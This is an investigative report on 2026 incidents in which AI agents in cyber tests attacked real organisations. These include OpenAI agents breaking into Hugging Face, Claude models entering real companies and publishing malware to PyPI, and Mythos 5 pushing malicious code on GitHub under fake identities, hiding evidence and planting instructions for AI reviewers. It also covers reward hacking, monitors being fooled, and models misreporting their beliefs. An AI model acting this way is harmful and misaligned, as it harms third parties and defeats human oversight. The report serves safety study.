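That language model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used the model for most of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule out lying.

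OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. During their first two visits, they had transcripts of only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set, which they believe covers a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board.

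### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI's first explanation, in its July statement, was that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". If so, the break-in would be a much more aggressive version of GPT-5 looking up Cybench walkthroughs.

But by the time of the attack, many of the agents already had what they needed to pass. Within hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could calculate its own. Greenblatt (2026) gives the time as four hours in a short summary that shares the investigation's title. One agent then captured its flag from the target machine and confirmed that it matched the calculated one.

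According to the software developer Simon Willison, the agents didn't simply submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which had been public since 11 May. They learned about the judge from the paper and concluded that it would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They didn't know that OpenAI had left the judge out. As Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have had full marks just by submitting the calculated flags.

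Instead, the agents spent much of the next two days looking for a way past a check that did not exist. Some tried to fool it by altering the records of their own runs, but the only successes investigators found were small-scale tests. Others began searching Hugging Face for recordings of earlier ExploitGym runs, or anything else that might reveal how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents and list the reasons they gave for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July.

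| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

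Most agents had more than one reason. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the two categories overlap. For instance, a record of a successful run would reveal both a solution and what the scorer had accepted.

OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The agents did look for solutions, and they downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many of its tasks with ExploitGym. But beliefs about the scorer better explain what most of the agents did, because an agent that already has its flag and thinks its task is impossible has little use for a solution. In August OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver, but added that in many cases the agents kept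 attacking days after they had found the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

If the agents had known how OpenAI's scorer worked, many of them would probably have submitted their calculated flags and stopped. The agents might then not have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have recorded a very high but meaningless score.

Misunderstood instructions might explain some of the chess results, but they cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to use only the specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One agent acknowledged that it was not part of the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

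A few agents refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after another vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person. Both were using a computer that agents had broken into, so their ethical reasoning limited which tactics they used but did not stop the attack.

Agents also treated messages from other agents as if they carried authority. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

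### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI looked for what had pushed the agents this far. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The other 700 tasks made up only 7 percent. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up:

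(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

The simplest reading is that agents looked for another way when they could not do the task honestly. The events of May fit this reading, since the agent with the spreadsheet and the agent looking for the protein file both had tasks they couldn't complete. The misconfigured AISI test, in which an agent attacked the institute's own systems, fits it too.

Running time probably explains part of the ratio. An agent stops when it solves its task, so stuck agents run longer and have more time to find the board and post on it.

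Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard. On the other hand, Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym team thinks 30 to 40 percent of the benchmark's tasks, or about 270 to 360, can't be solved with the intended flaw. That estimate can be consistent with only 198 unsolved tasks if OpenAI's scorer gave credit for flags that agents had obtained through other flaws.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer. It had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI said that its models rarely gave up on a task and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time.

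Longer runs would raise participation even if the agents' willingness never changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 percent chance of coming across the board in any hour and always joins when it does. After t hours the chance that it has joined is

1 − 0.99ᵗ

which is 2 percent after two hours and 38 percent after two days. OpenAI's finding can't separate this effect from a growing willingness to break rules. Either way, long runs on tasks with no solution and no accepted way to stop are risky. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip an impossible item in a data-entry task, gaming nearly disappeared.

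### Cheating that training had rewarded

OpenAI then reviewed the internal model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent used a flaw in this setup to get the original and copied it into its answer. It received a positive reward, so training made such behaviour more likely.

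In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specific "updated" time. The site gave it no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, took control of the machine and changed the time there. Training rewarded that too. The agent had followed the instruction exactly, which makes it hard for a scorer to mark the result wrong. OpenAI notes that people often want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

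OpenAI reviewed the transcripts and found that cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the internal model. Out-of-bounds probing, in which agents explore and exploit the systems around their task, also increased over the part of one run that OpenAI charted. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as common, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together using an approved tool.

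This is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiments in which models that learned harmless hacks went on to hack in new settings. But OpenAI was analysing its own records, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. A rise during training doesn't prove that those rewards caused the attack. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the faulty tasks and see whether it still looked for a way out of ExploitGym.

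### The effect of OpenAI's production set-up

The agents in the July tests ran without most of the protections used in OpenAI's products. They had short, generic instructions, and no second model checked risky actions before the agents took them. OpenAI also hadn't applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests, but has since started doing so.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's request). OpenAI reports a similar drop with the setup of Codex, its coding agent, whose system prompt encourages it to stay within bounds.

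This is far larger than the roughly fourfold drop in cheating that Kouremetis got from strict prohibitions, though the two studies measured different things. OpenAI calls its Codex experiments preliminary and gives no underlying rates, so a hundredfold drop could mean from 50 percent to 0.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The word "can" also leaves open how typical the result is.

In a test with tens of thousands of agents, even a very low rate may not be low enough. A single agent found both the usable Hugging Face accounts and the first way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others built on its work. Suppose 100 agents in such a test would normally make a discovery like that. After a hundredfold drop, the expected number would be one, and there would still be about a 63 percent chance that at least one agent made the discovery. The production set-up would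 presumably also make other agents less willing to join in, so any attack would probably stay much smaller.

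## Claude models that attacked real companies in misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found nothing else as serious.

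The four incidents happened in seven runs, each involving 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, so unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of anything to get online. The prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope, so Claude had no rule for what to do if it noticed that it had internet access.

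### Four models and what they made of the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and the 433 users in its database were real, but it still downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

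Three other runs of the exercise targeted the same company and went much the same way. In all four, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. During the attack it found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It expected the fictional company to install the package. Registering took most of the run, and at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged.

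PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of the systems leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model mistook the companies' scanners for scripted characters in the exercise, and was preparing another package when its time ran out. It did nothing to limit the damage, which was limited because PyPI and the security companies were looking for malware.

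An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, tried to get into several and succeeded with one. More than 400 actions after these attacks began, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

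The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort because it could no longer solve the task. A fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It continued until its token budget ran out. The model never described its environment as simulated, but it assumed that the machines were part of the exercise. It considered that they might not be in only about 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

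Anthropic is least worried about this last case, because the model tried to stop. At least two of the four tasks had become impossible by the time the model looked elsewhere, much like the tasks that filled the OpenAI agents' message board. To test whether being able to quit would have helped the internal research model, Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty. When restarted from the point where it found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from the later point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

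### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its test.) Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models it then knew were involved had stopped without prompting.

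A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, called them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic now wrote that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. The new interpretation rests mainly on experiments with the first three incidents, because Anthropic had found the fourth too recently to study in the same depth.

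One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. The researchers took each command output the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1 percent of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66 and 31 percent during the period when it was debating whether the systems were real.

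The gap is partly reasonable. The separate copies did not have the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access, and a model that has read this should need more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts out 99 percent sure that everything is simulated, and that each result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results are independent, then after n of them the odds that the internet is real are

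3ⁿ / 99

The probability is still about 3 percent after one result, but it is 71 percent after five and over 99 percent after ten. Given the prompt, a model could reasonably dismiss the first few signs, but not hundreds. In practice, the results would not be fully independent, because a very good simulation would look real in many ways at once. But Mythos 5 could have run tests to determine whether it was in a simulation, as the internal research model at least tried to do, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

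The researchers also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. About 180 actions later, the rate had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the model published the package. The evidence that the systems were real had grown stronger throughout, so it can't explain the fall.

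The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent after the follow-up question.

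None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew its environment was real and hid that knowledge. Anthropic looked for signs of this with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

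### Resampling the transcripts

A model's written reasoning and its answers to questions are both its own accounts of itself, so the researchers used resampling to find out what its actions depended on. They cut a transcript off just before an important action, changed something in it, and let the model continue many times. Another language model then judged whether each continuation included the harmful action. If changing a piece of evidence doesn't change how often the model takes the harmful action, the action probably didn't depend on that evidence.

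For Mythos 5, the researchers edited the results of earlier commands to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly fake, for example by adding genuine or false security certificates. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, evidence of a real internet increased how often it wrote that its target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of continuations. It still went outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. In one, it wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

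This changed only when a single added line stated explicitly that the system was live on the public internet and not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so evidence of this gave it no new information. It mostly assumed that it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 percent of the time, and it often supposed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. In the resampling experiments, it raised such questions unprompted only 1.5 percent of the time.

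The next table shows how often the model acted against the real company after different changes to the transcript. "Went further" means it changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past the system's access controls.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
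| Note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The notice cut the total from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of what remained was reading. Opus 4.7 therefore seems more careless about permission than indifferent to it. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it would acknowledge that the target might be real and then act the same way.

The two models differ less when the cue is an instruction. Mythos 5 also obeyed a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope, if the reminder was recent enough. It stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read. That rate fell to 55 percent after one turn of its own work, 45 percent after two, and 40 percent after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two models. The models were already well into an attack when they read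 the reminder, so a rule given at the start of a run might last longer. It could still wear off over a 30-hour run.

Resampling also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. When the researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. It never stopped when they made the company look fictitious, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

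A rate of 5.5 percent per ten actions may still add up. If each stretch of ten actions is a fresh chance to stop, the probability that the model has stopped after n stretches is

1 − 0.945ⁿ

which is about 68 percent after 200 actions. But if the model keeps reasoning in the same way each time, a continuation that doesn't stop early may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth. Either way, the model might easily have gone on attacking for much longer.

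All these rates come from transcripts in which the model had already done a good deal of harm or was about to. A model may continue partly because the transcript shows it behaving that way, so the rates don't measure how often a fresh run would get that far.

### Replications in simulated tests

Anthropic therefore also built new tests that start from the beginning. In one, a capture-the-flag task has no solution inside its stated scope, and the model can reach a simulated internet. An AI auditor plays the part of the outside world. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In separate tests, models had ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

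| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag test | Attempted sandbox escape in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But in the capture-the-flag test they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real systems. The sandbox tests give clearer evidence of progress. In those tests, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5, which counts against Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was the worst of its models in every replication.

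The capture-the-flag rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often ordinary users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

A deeper difficulty is that the internet in these tests really was simulated. In every severely harmful run, the model wrote that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that correctly recognizes a test and plays along has done nothing wrong, and these runs do not show whether it would also mistake the real internet for a simulation. The PyPI incident had already shown that Mythos 5, at least, could make that mistake.

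Anthropic also had newer models continue the original transcripts, with similarly mixed results. When they started just before the decision to publish the package, Opus 5 held back every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 almost never held back when it started from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. From the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of continuations and Opus 5 in none.

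### Reward hacking and other possible causes in training

A third replication imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, with weaknesses so simple that a model's willingness to attack mattered more than its skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated platform. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, using 80 of its own tasks that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. That version attacked the platform in 38 percent of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding cheating in training can lead to attacks like the one in July, and it is close to a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's records could not provide. It does not show that the smaller number of exploitable tasks left in ordinary training caused the Claude incidents.

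Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was only simulated. In one episode, it had no payment card to buy a ticket with, so it used a colleague's. The model was right that these environments were simulated. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Still, a model that has spent nearly all its training in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

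Anthropic seems to have made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out one kind of training task. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks that it could not legitimately finish, where it earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version without these tasks because staff found it much more usable and the company's tests at the time showed only a small difference in behaviour. It now calls this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers went back to a midpoint in Mythos 5's training and continued with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

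The bias also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that checks transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied on language models to grade most of the results. In September it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published in October,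 was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

### Irregular and the other developers' models

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the exercise that used the real company's name. Irregular normally checks that the names it invents don't belong to anyone, but it missed this one and attributes the mistake to "human oversight". The instructions gave models the internal addresses where they should find the simulated target, but nothing forbade them to look elsewhere.

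Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But most runs never led the model to a real company, so these rates are weak evidence of what a model does when it finds one. Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about skill, but Anthropic's experiments tested willingness, and its models differed greatly in that respect.

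In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected to Irregular's claim that the cases its customers had disclosed were "not materially separate incidents". He said a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. Irregular also traced the issue to a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario and affected a different organisation.

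It is not entirely clear who was responsible for the open connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepted that it could have checked the connections and watched the runs itself. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic has set new rules for its suppliers.

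Other developers' models behaved similarly in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, then found and used credentials for the site. Like the Claude models, it had been told that it had no internet access. Irregular's description suggests that several developers' models attacked the same site, which may explain the accounts that Opus 4.7 found there.

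On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems after what Meta called a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed those systems. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask for the model's instructions and full transcripts (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether the model's task had a solution, and whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points to find out why it acted as it did. Anthropic answered much the same questions about Claude in its assessment a month later.

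Google's Gemini also broke into the systems of three companies in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, although Irregular said it had notified all the developers concerned in late July.

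Gemini stopped all three times once it recognised that the companies were real, which is better than what Opus 4.7 did with the same knowledge. But three cases are not enough to show that Gemini would reliably stop again. The internal research model also stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped in only about one in eighteen continuations.

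## Agents that targeted real developers in a UK government test

In its test of 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. No agent broke out of a sandbox, but some used this access to target people who maintain public software.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network that imitates a real organisation's. Seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and accepts that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

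### Rates by run

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
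| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Counting runs is more reliable than counting actions because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Dividing Mythos 5's 17 actions by its 43 runs would give a misleading 40 percent.

The rates by run are still rough. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 11 to 35 percent for Mythos 5 and under 1 to about 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap as large as the one between the two models' rates would then arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left online, so one agent's decision may have affected several runs.

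These rates come from one very hard kind of task, run with the classifiers off, open internet access and, in some runs, faulty instructions, so they are not general rates for either model. A routine request, such as tidying a spreadsheet, creates none of these conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### The attempt on a public software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code. The model searched GitHub for related projects and chose one whose maintainer had no connection to the test.

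Mythos 5 planned a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target installs. It opened an account, proposed a change to the project with malicious code inside, and emailed the maintainers under invented names to press them to approve it. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages.

Someone outside the project then warned publicly that the change contained malware. Mythos 5 denied it and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The model planned to delay this endorsement by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report. It then used the first account to thank the supposed reviewer for verifying the code.

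The Record reports that the agent also rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and said the malicious part had got in by accident. According to XenoSpectrum, it pretended to fix the problem while trying to add the malicious code again. It stopped only when its token budget ran out. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours.

Nobody approved the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

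AISI staff noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. The agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, and general security monitoring flagged the unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. Because the Tor traffic triggered the alarm, an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

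One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The agents, which AISI was testing separately, made contact through a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had built their message board on a service inside the company.

The UK test also differed from the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests because Mythos 5 hid evidence from the people it was trying to persuade. Anthropic wrote in September that in those incidents Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents.

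Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the review. The model also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Nobody has confirmed that any of this compromised a system.

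In six of the eight runs, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This seems to conflict with AISI's August statement that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Both could be true if the computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox, because guessing the password would then have given the agent more control over that machine but would not have let it escape.

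### The causes that AISI identified

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence. The agents were trying to solve the range, and when one route failed they looked for another. AISI never told them to deceive anyone and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Some of the instructions made matters worse by mistakenly prohibiting use of the network that the intended solution required, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Many of the attacks by OpenAI's agents and some of those by Claude had also come after the agents hit this kind of obstacle.

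AISI also reports evidence against this explanation. In some runs, agents acted out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. However, a solvable task may still look impossible to an agent that keeps failing at it, and Mythos 5 failed repeatedly before it turned to GitHub. If so, the trigger is repeated failure, which testers can't remove by checking that every task has a solution.

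AISI had also set no explicit limits on what agents could do online. The technical report lists this among five possible factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as intended) needed such instructions. In its own study of cheating, from the same month, AISI had found that every model it tested sometimes broke explicit rules.

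The faulty instructions give a rough idea of how much a prohibition would have helped. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received them in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network anyway in 7. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with out-of-scope actions on the internet.) The model may have guessed, correctly, that the rule was an error. Even so, it might well have overridden a rule about the internet too.

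The remaining causes are the open connection and the lack of a live monitoring system that could block the agents' actions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents involved different containment failures but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it needed monitoring.

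Live monitoring could have shortened the attack, and blocking internet access would have prevented it, but the lack of these safeguards doesn't explain why the agent chose to attack. All seven models had internet access and no live monitoring, yet five of them took no out-of-scope action in 44 runs, and Mythos 5 took none in 34 of its 43 runs.

Some observers thought the behavior needed little explanation. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no classifiers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This explains the methods well, because human attackers also lie to people and invent identities. It explains the choice of victim less well, since AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network and the agent picked a stranger's project based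 on a keyword search.

### Replaying the attack with more evidence

AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. The follow-ups are not fully independent, because the two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional. During the original run, the model had called the people it targeted "personas".

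When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. For the experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real.

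Starting from each version, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with another AI model inventing the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They also asked the tested model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With around four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 continuations. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

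Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

A model could show this gap without knowingly doing harm, because a direct question about harm makes it consider something it might otherwise have overlooked. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the continuations with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered the harm, which is careless but different from recognising it and going ahead.

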